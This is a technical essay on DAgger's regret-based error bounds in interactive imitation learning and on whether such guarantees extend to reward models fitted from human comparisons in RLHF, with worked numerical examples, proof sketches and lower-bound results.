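# No-regret guarantees in interactive imitation learning, and whether they carry over to learned reward models

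## Asking an expert for actions and asking a labeller for comparisons

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning where a program learns a task from an expert's behaviour. In the simplest form, the expert performs the task many times and the program learns to predict what the expert did. In interactive imitation learning, the expert answers questions during training about situations the program has reached. The best-known interactive method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and proved that, under stated conditions, its errors grow in proportion to the length of the task rather than the square of that length.

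In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, people pick the better of two outputs instead of demonstrating what to do. Developers fit a scoring function, called the reward model, to many such choices, then train the program to produce outputs that score well. They often repeat this in rounds, in a process much like DAgger. The program runs, people judge what it did, and developers add the new judgments to the old ones before fitting again. It is less clear whether DAgger's guarantee still holds, because the proof uses facts about expert actions that comparisons may not provide.

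### Policies, states and the first mistake

The racing game Super Tux Kart, on which Ross and colleagues tried their method, illustrates the basic terms. At each step, the program receives an image of the track, which is the state, and outputs a joystick value between −1 and 1, which is the action. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in one episode. The program steers five times a second, so a lap of roughly 1000 steps lasts a little over three minutes.

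Each action in each state has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the kart leaves the track and 0 if it stays on. The total cost of a policy, J(π), is the expected sum of these costs over T steps. A policy's induced distribution, d_π, describes how often each state appears when that policy drives many laps. The total cost is T times the average cost of the policy's actions over d_π, so a policy affects its total cost through both the actions it picks and the states it reaches.

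Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to copy an expert's actions, but only in states the expert visited. A good driver stays near the middle of the track, so nearly all the training images show the middle of the track. The learner copies the driver with small errors, and sooner or later one of them carries the kart towards the edge. The image there is unlike any in the training set, so the learner's next action is close to a guess. A bad guess takes the kart further out, where the images are even less familiar. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already traced this compounding of errors to the way a learned policy influences the inputs it is later tested on.

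More demonstrations do not necessarily help. In the kart experiment, which used a track floating in space, the cloned policy fell off about as often after many expert laps as after a few. The laps were much alike, and hardly any contained a recovery. Language-model agents have the same problem. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, train models to repair software, where the state is the whole history of commands and outputs so far. One wrong edit early in a run can produce a history that no expert run contains.

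### The two loops

DAgger's remedy is to let the learner drive while the expert says what the right steering would have been. The table shows this loop beside the one for collecting comparisons from a labeller.

| Step | Expert actions | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The current policy drives and visits states | The current policy produces two or more responses to each prompt |
| Ask | The expert gives the right action for every visited state | A labeller says which response in a pair is better |
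| Store | The new state–action pairs join all earlier ones | The new comparisons join all earlier ones |
| Fit | Supervised learning refits the policy on everything | Supervised learning refits the reward model on everything |
| Optimise | No further step | Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score well on the reward model |

In DAgger's first round, the expert usually drives, which produces ordinary demonstrations. After that, the learner mostly steers the kart, while the expert's choices are recorded as labels but not carried out. The dataset can then include images of the track's edge labelled "steer back". The expert may also control a random share of the steps, which shrinks over the rounds, because the earliest policies make many mistakes and spend time in states that better policies rarely reach. After 15 rounds of one lap each, Ross and colleagues had a policy that never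 fell off the track.

The expert need not be a person. Ross and colleagues used a planning program with full access to the game's internal state for Super Mario Bros., and Li and colleagues have a larger language model label every turn that a smaller one takes. The expert must be able to answer both of the questions that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) distinguishes: whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done.

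Often no expert can say which action to take. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for training behaviours that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human's. While the policy acted and learned from the current reward model, a person compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and the system kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Each comparison typically took the person three to five seconds. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, whereas DAgger's expert labels every step.

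For language models, theorists usually treat the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action, which makes the horizon T equal to 1. Errors then cannot compound within an episode, and the gap between T and T², which is the whole gain in DAgger's theorem, disappears. The mismatch between training data and use still arises between one round of training and the next.

This is easiest to see when developers go through the comparison loop only once. They sample responses from an initial policy, collect comparisons, fit a reward model and then optimise against it for as long as they like. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the resulting overoptimisation, in which the policy's responses gradually stop resembling those used to fit the reward model, and the scores keep rising while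 the quality as people judge it stalls or falls. The paper attributes this partly to misspecification, meaning that no reward model in the class matches human judgement exactly. The model that best fits the old responses is then generally not the best fit for the new ones, and even unlimited comparisons of old responses would not close the gap.

This is almost the same problem as the kart at the edge of the track, with the reward model as the learner that has no training data for the situation. The matching remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues mention that option but reweight the old comparisons instead, because collecting new ones takes money and time. Some large developers do collect new comparisons. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the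 systems whose training has used the iterated loop.

### Regret over three rounds

Ordinary statistics assumes that training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Neither loop satisfies this assumption, because the policy chosen in one round determines what data are collected in the next. DAgger's proof therefore uses online learning theory, which makes no assumption about how rounds are related. In this setting, the learner makes a choice in each round and then finds out the loss it incurs.

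*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the subject with a guessing game. In each round, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, an opponent reveals the true number, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. A natural strategy, called Follow-the-Leader, is to guess the fixed number that would have done best so far, which in this game is the average of the numbers already revealed. If the learner opens with 0.5 and the opponent's numbers are 1, 0 and 1, the learner's three guesses are 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

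| Round | Guess | True number | Learner's loss | Loss of always guessing 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Total | | | 1.50 | 0.67 |

In hindsight, the best single guess was 2/3. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight, here 1.50 − 0.67 = 0.83, or about 0.28 per round. Orabona proves that in this game Follow-the-Leader's regret after N rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln N, whatever numbers the opponent picks. After 1000 rounds, regret is at most 32, or 0.032 per round. A method is no-regret if its average regret goes to zero as N grows.

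A learner can have small regret and still have a large loss, because regret is relative to the best fixed guess. In the table, that guess had a loss of 0.22 per round, so a learner with zero regret would have had the same loss. This loss is the hindsight error, and it depends on how good the best model in the class is.

In each round of DAgger, the learner chooses a policy and runs a batch of laps with it, and the loss measures how far that policy departs from the expert on the states visited in those laps. Refitting the policy on all the data so far is Follow-the-Leader. The comparison loop fits the same template if the reward model replaces the policy as the learner's choice, but the regret bound then applies to the reward model's predictions and does not by itself establish how well the policy performs.

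In reinforcement learning, "regret" also often means the reward lost relative to an optimal policy, as in the monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* by Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026). A reward model can have low regret in the hindsight sense while the policy trained on it has high regret in this other sense.

### From comparisons to rewards

To fit a reward model, one needs an assumption about how a labeller's choices arise from rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The model gives the probability that the labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ as

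P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 2 with probability 0.88. The log loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)). This is 0.31 if the model's reward for the preferred response is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. Fitting the model means finding the reward function with the smallest total loss.

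This is a strong assumption about people. It rules out cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their labellers, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so add any constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x:

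(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities and the log loss unchanged, so rewards of 3 and 2 fit exactly as well as rewards of 103 and 102. A labeller who thinks both responses are excellent and one who thinks both are terrible can give identical answers, and no number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt will distinguish them. This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of response, because the ranking for each prompt stays the same, but it matters to any method that uses the level of the reward. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) removes it by measuring reward relative to the average reward of a fixed "calibration" policy, and Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to have mean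 zero.

### Coverage and the KL penalty

A reward model can be accurate only where it has data, and coverage is the usual measure of this. The coverage coefficient of a policy is the largest ratio between the probability the policy gives an output and the probability the data source gives it. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the data source produces A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. A policy that always answers A has a coefficient of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, while one that always answers B has a coefficient of 1/0.01, or 100.

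If each comparison uses two independent draws from the source, only about 20 in 1000 will set A against B, and the rest will pair a response with itself. If the source never produces B, the coefficient for the second policy is infinite and the labeller never judges B. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a fixed dataset alone cannot support consistent improvement when the optimal policy's coefficient is infinite.

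A guarantee may require the data to cover every policy in the class, or only a comparator policy, the one it compares the learner with. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that the coefficient for a single optimal policy is often much smaller than the largest over all policies. In the example, the same data cover one policy very well and another poorly.

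A KL penalty is the standard way to keep a policy near its data. Training maximises the average reward minus β times KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The KL term is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π_ref gives A and B the probabilities above, a policy that always answers B has a KL of ln 100, about 4.6.

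The penalty limits the average log ratio, whereas coverage concerns the worst ratio. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Importance of Online Data* that the worst ratio can be large even when the average log ratio is small. If the reference policy gives B one chance in a million and the new policy gives it one in a hundred, the KL is only about 0.08, but the ratio for B is 10,000. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that policies within a given KL of the reference have a reasonably small coverage coefficient.

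### Naming the answer or ranking the proposals

Just before a right-hand bend, the kart's correct steering is +0.4, but the policy proposes −0.8 and −0.3. An expert asked for an action gives +0.4, while a labeller asked to compare the two proposals says that −0.3 is better. The comparison is correct and somewhat useful, but both proposals would send the kart off the track. A reward model might extrapolate that steering further right is better still. Whether it does so correctly depends on the shape of the model and on comparisons made elsewhere, since nobody has compared a right turn here.

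An expert who labels actions gives the right one even when the policy would never have found it, whereas a labeller who compares responses can only rank those proposed. The policy normally proposes them, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* notes that standard sampling relies only on the policy's own randomness for exploration. Repeating the comparison loop therefore keeps the reward model up to date with what the policy now does, but it may leave out a better response that the policy hardly ever produces. This raises the question of how much of DAgger's guarantee still holds.

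Proofs can show which extra conditions would be enough for no-regret guarantees to carry over to learned reward models, and impossibility results can show that some such condition is necessary. But the worst case may be rare in practice, and conditions such as Bradley-Terry choices may not hold. Simulations replace the person with something whose preferences the experimenter knows. Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic labeller that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and Ackermann and colleagues describe the now common gold reward model, a larger fixed model that stands in for human judgement. With either one, an experimenter can observe the learned reward diverging from the true reward, though a stand-in doesn't make a tired labeller's mistakes unless someone programs them in. Reports from deployed systems involve real labellers and real stakes, but there is no true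 reward to check against. Developers also tend to change the data, the model and the instructions to labellers between rounds, which makes it hard to attribute any improvement to the feedback loop itself.

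## The proof for expert actions: from low regret to low cost

The proof of DAgger's guarantee has two parts. The first uses online learning to show that at least one policy in the sequence rarely disagrees with the expert in the states that policy itself reaches. The second uses a telescoping sum to show that rare disagreement leads to low total cost. The proof uses the expert's actions at several points, and a comparison might replace them at some points but not others, so the steps need separate treatment.

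### How a cloned policy's mistakes compound

The baseline is behaviour cloning. Write π* for the expert's policy, and suppose a cloned policy π disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell proved that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state. While the expert drives, let ε_t be the chance that the learner would have acted differently at step t. These chances average ε over the T steps, so they add up to Tε. When the learner drives, it does exactly what the expert would have done until their first disagreement, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the kart may be somewhere the expert never went, where a low error rate on the expert's states doesn't limit the learner's errors. Each remaining step costs at most 1, and at most T steps remain, so the added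 cost is at most Tε × T.

Costs can grow as fast as T²ε. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, use a problem called CLIFF, in which one wrong action sends the learner over an edge and it then incurs a cost of 1 per step until the episode ends. Suppose the learner errs only at the first step, with probability Tε, so its error rate averaged over the expert's T steps is ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it has a 10% chance of falling and incurring a cost of 100, so its expected cost is 10, which equals T²ε. With ε = 0.01, it falls every time and its cost is 100. That is the maximum over 100 steps, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) accordingly gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε.

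CLIFF puts all the errors at the worst possible moment. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen with errors spread evenly. A program predicts a sequence one output at a time and has an error rate of ε when the previous output, which it takes as input, is correct. When it runs on its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 29, compared with 1 if the errors were independent. The same formula applies if outputs take two values and each error flips the later outputs until another error flips them back.

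These are worst cases. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that a learner needs only one expert trajectory to match the expert perfectly in Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth. This observation is one source of later doubts about DAgger's advantage.

### Remedies before DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's first remedy, forward training, uses a separate policy for every time step. The first policy learns what the expert does at the start. The learner then runs that policy for one step, and the expert's action in the resulting state becomes training data for the second policy, and so on. Each policy is trained on the same distribution of states it is used on, which stops errors from compounding. But a lap of 1000 steps needs 1000 policies, trained in order, and stopping training early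 leaves the last part of the lap without a policy.

Daumé and colleagues' SEARN (2009) and Ross and Bagnell's SMILe avoid this by using the same random mixture of policies at every step. The mixture starts as the expert, and each round replaces a little of the expert with a newly trained policy. In SMILe, the chance of following the expert after n rounds is (1 − α)^n. The proofs require each change to be very small. For SMILe, α is of order 1/T², and training takes about T² log T rounds. SEARN uses a step size of order 1/T³ and about T³ ln T rounds, according to Attia and Dayan's 2018 survey, *Global overview of Imitation Learning*. At T = 100, ignoring constants, these are roughly 46,000 rounds for SMILe and 4.6 million for SEARN. The final mixture also contains some bad policies, any of which may pick the next action.

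### DAgger's loop in full

DAgger trains a single policy, which can be deterministic. Let π̂_i be the learned policy in round i, and let the driving policy π_i follow the expert with probability β_i at each step and π̂_i otherwise. In each round, DAgger runs π_i for one or more episodes of T steps, adds the visited states and the expert's labels for them to the dataset, and fits π̂_(i+1) to the whole dataset. After N rounds, it returns the learned policy that does best on validation data. The first policy, π̂₁, can be any in the class, and with the usual β₁ = 1 the choice doesn't matter. After the first round, β_i can follow any schedule whose average over the rounds goes to zero as N grows. Ross and colleagues report that dropping it to zero in the second round often works best.

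What one would like is a policy with a low loss on its own induced distribution. Searching for it directly is hard, because any change to the policy also changes the states on which it has to perform. The problem is non-convex even if the loss is convex in every single state. DAgger gets around this by holding the states fixed once a round's episodes are over. Write ℓ(s, π) for the loss when policy π tries to match the expert in state s, and define the loss of round i as

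F_i(π) = the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_(π_i).

In these terms, Follow-the-Leader picks the policy with the lowest value of F₁ + … + F_i.

### From low regret to a policy that handles its own states

Suppose for now that the learner chooses every action, so π_i and π̂_i are the same. F_i(π) is the loss of any policy π on the states that π_i reached. The learner's loss in round i, F_i(π_i), is therefore the loss of π_i on its own induced distribution. We want this loss to be small, and regret is defined in terms of its sum over rounds.

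Write ε_N for the hindsight error, here the lowest average of F₁ to F_N that any single policy achieves, and γ_N for the average regret per round. By the definition of regret,

(1/N) × [F₁(π₁) + … + F_N(π_N)] = ε_N + γ_N.

The smallest of the policies' losses is at most their average, so some policy π̂ in the sequence has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states.

Suppose five rounds give losses of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04, an average of 0.11, and the best single policy would have averaged 0.03 over the same five batches of states. The average regret is then 0.08. At least one of the five policies must have a loss no higher than the 0.11 average, and here four do. The policies need not improve every round or converge.

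Follow-the-Leader does not have low regret for every loss, though. Suppose the learner picks a number x between −1 and 1 and its loss is gx, where g is 0.5 in the first round and then alternates between −1 and 1. From the second round on, the learner always picks the endpoint with the higher loss in that round. It loses 1 each time, while always choosing 0 would have lost nothing. Ross and colleagues therefore assume strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. The total loss over past rounds then has a sharp minimum, which one more round can move only slightly, and the average regret shrinks as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors.

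For a linear classifier, the number of disagreements is not convex, so in practice the learner minimises a convex upper bound on it, such as the hinge loss used in support vector machines. The ε in the theorem is then the average of this larger loss. A policy may disagree with the expert 1% of the time and still have an average hinge loss of 0.05, in which case the guarantee uses 0.05 rather than 0.01.

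### From rare disagreement to low cost

Imagine that the learned policy π drives for the first t steps and the expert drives the rest of the episode. Call this combination π_(1:t). At t = T the learner drives throughout, and at t = 0 the expert does. For an episode of three steps,

J(π) − J(π*) = [J(π_(1:3)) − J(π_(1:2))] + [J(π_(1:2)) − J(π_(1:1))] + [J(π_(1:1)) − J(π_(1:0))].

The sum telescopes, meaning its middle terms cancel. Each bracket compares two combinations that differ in a single step. In the middle bracket, the learner drives step 1 and the expert drives step 3 in both combinations, and only the driver of step 2 differs.

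The learner drives until step 2 in both episodes, so both reach it with the learner's own distribution of states. If the learner and the expert would take the same action there, the two episodes have the same expected cost. If not, their expected costs differ by what one wrong action adds when the expert takes over afterwards. Recoverability, u, is the largest possible value of this difference. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish the episode. Then Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) ≤ u for every action and every state the learner can reach.

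So the bracket for step t is at most u times the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t on its own states. If the loss ℓ is at least as large as the chance of disagreement in every state, adding up all T brackets gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is now the learner's average loss on its own induced distribution. No expert ever has to take over in this way during training. The half-and-half episodes exist only in the proof.

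Swamy and colleagues also write the sum the other way round, with the expert acting first and the learner finishing. This version counts disagreements on the expert's states, where a cloned policy has a low error rate. But the learner acts after each mistake and may never recover, so a single mistake can add T to the total cost. The bound is therefore T × Tε, the same as for cloning. DAgger improves on it by measuring errors on the learner's states, which makes the cost of a mistake depend on how well the expert would recover from it.

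How much this helps depends on u. In LOOP, the companion problem to CLIFF, the aim is to spend time in one particular state. A cloned policy that strays into a state absent from the demonstrations can keep making mistakes there until the end. An expert taking over would head straight back, so u = 1. On CLIFF, even the expert cannot leave the bottom, so u is about T, and uTε is no better than T²ε. Ross and colleagues note that u stays constant as T grows if the expert needs only a few steps after a wrong action to return to roughly the states it would have been in anyway. If the cost is disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1, since the wrong action has cost 1 and the expert makes no further ones.

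#### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements makes little sense for steering, because a controller that outputs +0.39 when the expert would choose +0.40 counts as disagreeing, and this will happen at nearly every step. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) states the recoverability condition in a form that covers this case, where the extra cost of action a must be at most u × ℓ(a, π*(s)). If ℓ is the absolute difference between the two actions, the condition holds if the cost Q changes by at most u per unit of steering. With u = 2 and T = 100, an average steering error of 0.05 on the learner's own states then adds at most 10 to the total cost.

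The controller in the kart experiment minimised squared error, which is smaller than the absolute error whenever the absolute error is between 0 and 1. A low training loss therefore does not directly imply either version of the condition.

Cloning can do much worse than T² when ε measures how far the learner's actions are from the expert's rather than how often they differ. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which the errors of a smooth learned policy compound exponentially with the horizon. Its lower bound on cost contains a factor of (17/16)^(T−2), about 380 at T = 100, until the cost reaches a ceiling. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell's theorem, because their ε counts every deviation from the expert, however small, as a full disagreement.

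### What the bounds come to

Combining the two arguments gives a policy π̂ in the sequence with

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N, so uTγ_N stays below a constant if the number of rounds is proportional to uT, up to logarithmic factors. Ross and colleagues therefore state the theorem as J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1). The table compares the main terms for an error rate of 0.01 and u = 2.

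| Horizon T | Cloning, T²ε | Largest possible cost | DAgger, uTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 1000 | 10,000 | 1000 | 20 |

At T = 100, any policy satisfies the cloning bound of 100, while DAgger's bound is 2 plus the regret term. Both are upper limits on added cost, so a cloned policy may do far better than its bound.

The comparison also uses the same value for two different error rates. For cloning, ε is the error on the expert's states, while for DAgger it is the hindsight error over the states of all N policies, including the poor early ones. A simple steering rule may fit images from the middle of the track almost perfectly but do less well when it must also fit images from the edges. If ε_N is 0.05, DAgger's bound at T = 100 rises to 10. ε_N would have to reach 0.5, a disagreement in half of all states, before the bound matched cloning's.

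The regret term can take many rounds to shrink. If the regret followed the bound from the guessing game, 4 + 4 ln N, bringing uTγ_N below 1 with uT = 200 would take about 8000 rounds. The kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds, so the theorem is a poor guide to how long training takes, though it is more useful for understanding how the cost grows with T.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes the result as one of two outcomes. Either the supervised learning problem becomes so hard that no policy in the class can fit the accumulated data with an error below ε, or some policy found during training matches the expert with only about Tε errors over the whole episode. A developer can tell which has happened because a failure to fit shows up in the training loss.

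### When the expert shares the driving

If β_i is above zero, the states in round i come from the mixture π_i, so the loss no longer measures the learned policy π̂_i on exactly its own states. The correction for this is small. The learned policy chooses all T actions in an episode with probability (1 − β_i)^T, which is at least 1 − Tβ_i, and the states in those episodes are its own. The remaining episodes, a share of at most Tβ_i, can differ, so the absolute differences in probability between the two state distributions add up to at most 2Tβ_i. With T = 100 and β_i = 0.001, this bound is 0.2.

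Two distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so the limit is useless in rounds where β_i exceeds 1/T. Ross and colleagues simply charge those rounds the maximum. If there are n_β of them, β_i never rises from one round to the next, and no loss exceeds ℓ_max, the guarantee for the best policy's loss on its own states becomes

ε_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max/N) × [n_β + T × (sum of β_i over the later rounds)].

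Working this out for T = 100 and ℓ_max = 1 gives the following.

| Schedule for β_i | Rounds with β_i above 1/T | Extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the first round, then 0 | 1 | 2/N |
| Halves every round | 7 | 17/N |
| Falls by 10% every round | 44 | 107/N |

All three go to zero as N grows, but the third takes many more rounds. In the Mario experiment, progress was also slowest under the 10% schedule.

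### A finite number of episodes

So far the proof has assumed that each F_i is known exactly, which would take infinitely many episodes per round. In practice the learner collects m episodes per round. Episodes from different rounds aren't independent, so the usual bounds on sampling error don't apply.

The repair is to compare each episode's average loss with the value one would have expected just before running it. Given everything that happened earlier, this difference has mean zero, even though the expectation itself changes from round to round. A sequence of differences with this property forms a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far its average can stray from zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, finite sampling adds at most

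ℓ_max × √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN))

to the loss, and the hindsight error becomes the loss of the best policy on the recorded data, which a developer can at least estimate by fitting a policy to all of it.

With uT = 200, ℓ_max = 1 and 95% confidence, this term adds less than 1 to the total cost only after about 240,000 episodes, or 24 million labelled states. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis using strong convexity would show that on the order of T log(T/δ) episodes are enough, which is about 760 in this example, ignoring constants.

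### Choosing a policy from the sequence

The proof shows that the sequence contains a good policy but doesn't identify which one it is. One can look for it by testing each policy on fresh episodes. The policy being tested must choose the actions in those episodes, because the theorem concerns its loss on the states it reaches itself, not on states another policy reaches.

The alternative is to pick one of the N policies at random at the start of each episode and use it throughout. The telescoping bound applies to each policy separately, so the average cost of the N policies is at most J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N), the same bound as for the best policy. Li and Zhang state the theorem in this form. Bagnell writes that the last policy is often good enough in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee this, because one bad policy barely changes an average over thousands.

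### The assumptions, numbered

Later sections refer to these conditions by number.

1. **Labels on visited states.** The expert can name the right action in any state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never have entered. Otherwise nobody can compute the loss of a round.

2. **A loss that upper-bounds disagreement.** In every state, the loss is at least the chance that the learner and the expert choose differently. For continuous actions, the extra cost of an action must be at most u times its loss.

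3. **Convexity.** The loss is strongly convex in whatever the learner adjusts, or some other no-regret method is available. Bagnell lists linear predictors, kernel machines and Gaussian processes as settings with formal results, and adds that DAgger often works well outside them. Li and Zhang obtain low regret for general policy classes with discrete actions, but they assume a solver for the classification problem and an exploration distribution that covers the states of every policy in the class.

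4. **Low hindsight error on every induced distribution.** Some single policy in the class must fit the expert well on the states of all the rounds together. If the class contains the expert's policy and that policy is deterministic, the hindsight error is zero. Otherwise it depends on where the learner's policies happen to go, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that this makes its size difficult to evaluate.

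5. **Recoverability.** One wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and u is much smaller than T.

6. **A fixed, competent expert.** The guarantee is relative to J(π*), so a learner that copies a bad driver faithfully still satisfies it. The same π* also has to supply the labels in every round and finish the episodes in the telescoping sum. An expert whose standards drift gives conflicting labels, and the hindsight error rises because no policy can fit them all.

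7. **A way to pick a good policy.** The developer can test each policy on its own states, or is willing to use a random choice from the whole sequence.

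## Limits on what querying the learner's own states can gain

The bounds from the last section, T²ε for behaviour cloning and uTε for DAgger, both take the error rate ε as given, so they don't show how much data a learner needs to reach a given ε, or whether a better method could learn more from the same demonstrations. Later work answers much of this, showing that DAgger's advantage disappears in some settings and remains in others for reasons that have little to do with the horizon.

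### When a mistake is final

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* considers problems with a finite number of states, |S|, where the right action in one state reveals nothing about the right action in another. For any method that learns from n expert trajectories, there is a problem on which its expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at least order |S|T²/n, capped at T. In that problem, copying the expert moves the learner to a newly drawn random state, and any other action sends it to a dead state, where it loses 1 unit of reward per step until the end. About |S|/n of the time, the newly drawn state appears in no demonstration, so the learner has to guess.

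Letting the learner query the expert during n episodes of its own does not help. If it departs from the expert, it lands in the dead state, where labels are useless. It learns most by following the expert's labels, which produces another demonstration. With a deterministic expert, behaviour cloning already matches the lower bound up to a constant, so DAgger cannot beat it here. This is consistent with DAgger's theorem because u is about T. Knowing in advance where each action leads does help, and reduces the extra cost to order |S|T^(3/2)/n. With 100 states, T = 100 and a million trajectories, that is 0.1 instead of 1, ignoring constants.

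Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, use three small decision problems, each with one good state that has a cost of 0 and other states that each have a cost of 1. The problems differ in how hard recovery is, measured by how many steps the expert needs to get back to the good state.

| Steps needed to return | Behaviour cloning, worst case | DAgger, worst case |
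|---|---|---|
| 1 | T²ε | Tε |
| k | T²ε | kTε |
| Return is impossible | T²ε | T²ε |

These differences matter only if the learner keeps making errors. Spencer and colleagues therefore sort imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations.

- **Easy.** The policy class contains the expert, so enough demonstrations drive ε to zero, and T²ε goes to zero with it.
- **Goldilocks.** The class does not contain the expert, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner visits. If C is the coverage coefficient for states, cloning's extra cost is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. A learner with a simulator can do better by giving more weight to demonstrations from the states it tends to reach. This brings the bound close to uTε with no further queries, as long as the learner estimates the weights accurately.
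- **Hard.** The class does not contain the expert, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits. Only here does the learner have to query the expert again.

Most standard benchmarks turned out to be easy for behaviour cloning. With 25 expert trajectories, it scored 500 out of 500 at balancing a pole on a cart, and 3258 against the expert's 3554 with a simulated hopping robot. It did worse with a four-legged robot, scoring 3353 against the expert's 4186, though scores there varied widely. Errors may compound very little on such benchmarks, so a method that beats cloning on them has not necessarily solved the problem of compounding errors.

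### Log loss removes the horizon gap

Even in the easy regime, demonstrations are finite, and one can ask how the error depends on T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse behaviour cloning with log loss, which is −ln of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action, summed over all steps. Let R be the largest possible total cost, which is at most T. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a class of |Π| policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy π̂ satisfies

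J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

When R = T, this bound grows in proportion to T and requires no queries. For T = 100, 1000 policies, 1000 trajectories and 95% confidence, it is about 8.5.

The proof works with whole trajectories. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. If they never disagree, their costs are equal, and if they do, their costs differ by at most R, so the learner's extra cost is at most Rρ. This probability is the same whether it is measured on the expert's episodes or the learner's, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement. The proof can therefore use the expert's states to bound the learner's extra cost on its own states, a step for which DAgger needs queries. Minimising log loss is a maximum-likelihood fit of the distribution of whole trajectories, and the error of that fit shrinks as ln|Π|/n regardless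 of trajectory length.

The older bound is still correct. A learner that falls at CLIFF's first step with probability p = Tε has an expected cost of T²ε. But n trajectories limit p to about ln|Π|/n, so the error rate ε is at most about ln|Π|/(nT), a factor of T smaller than the earlier analysis allowed for. The expected cost is therefore at most about T ln|Π|/n, with one factor of T instead of two.

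Interaction cannot improve on this in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1, on which every method, interactive or not, has an expected extra cost of at least order T/n. If the expert randomises, even interactive methods need on the order of T² trajectories in the worst case to learn anything useful.

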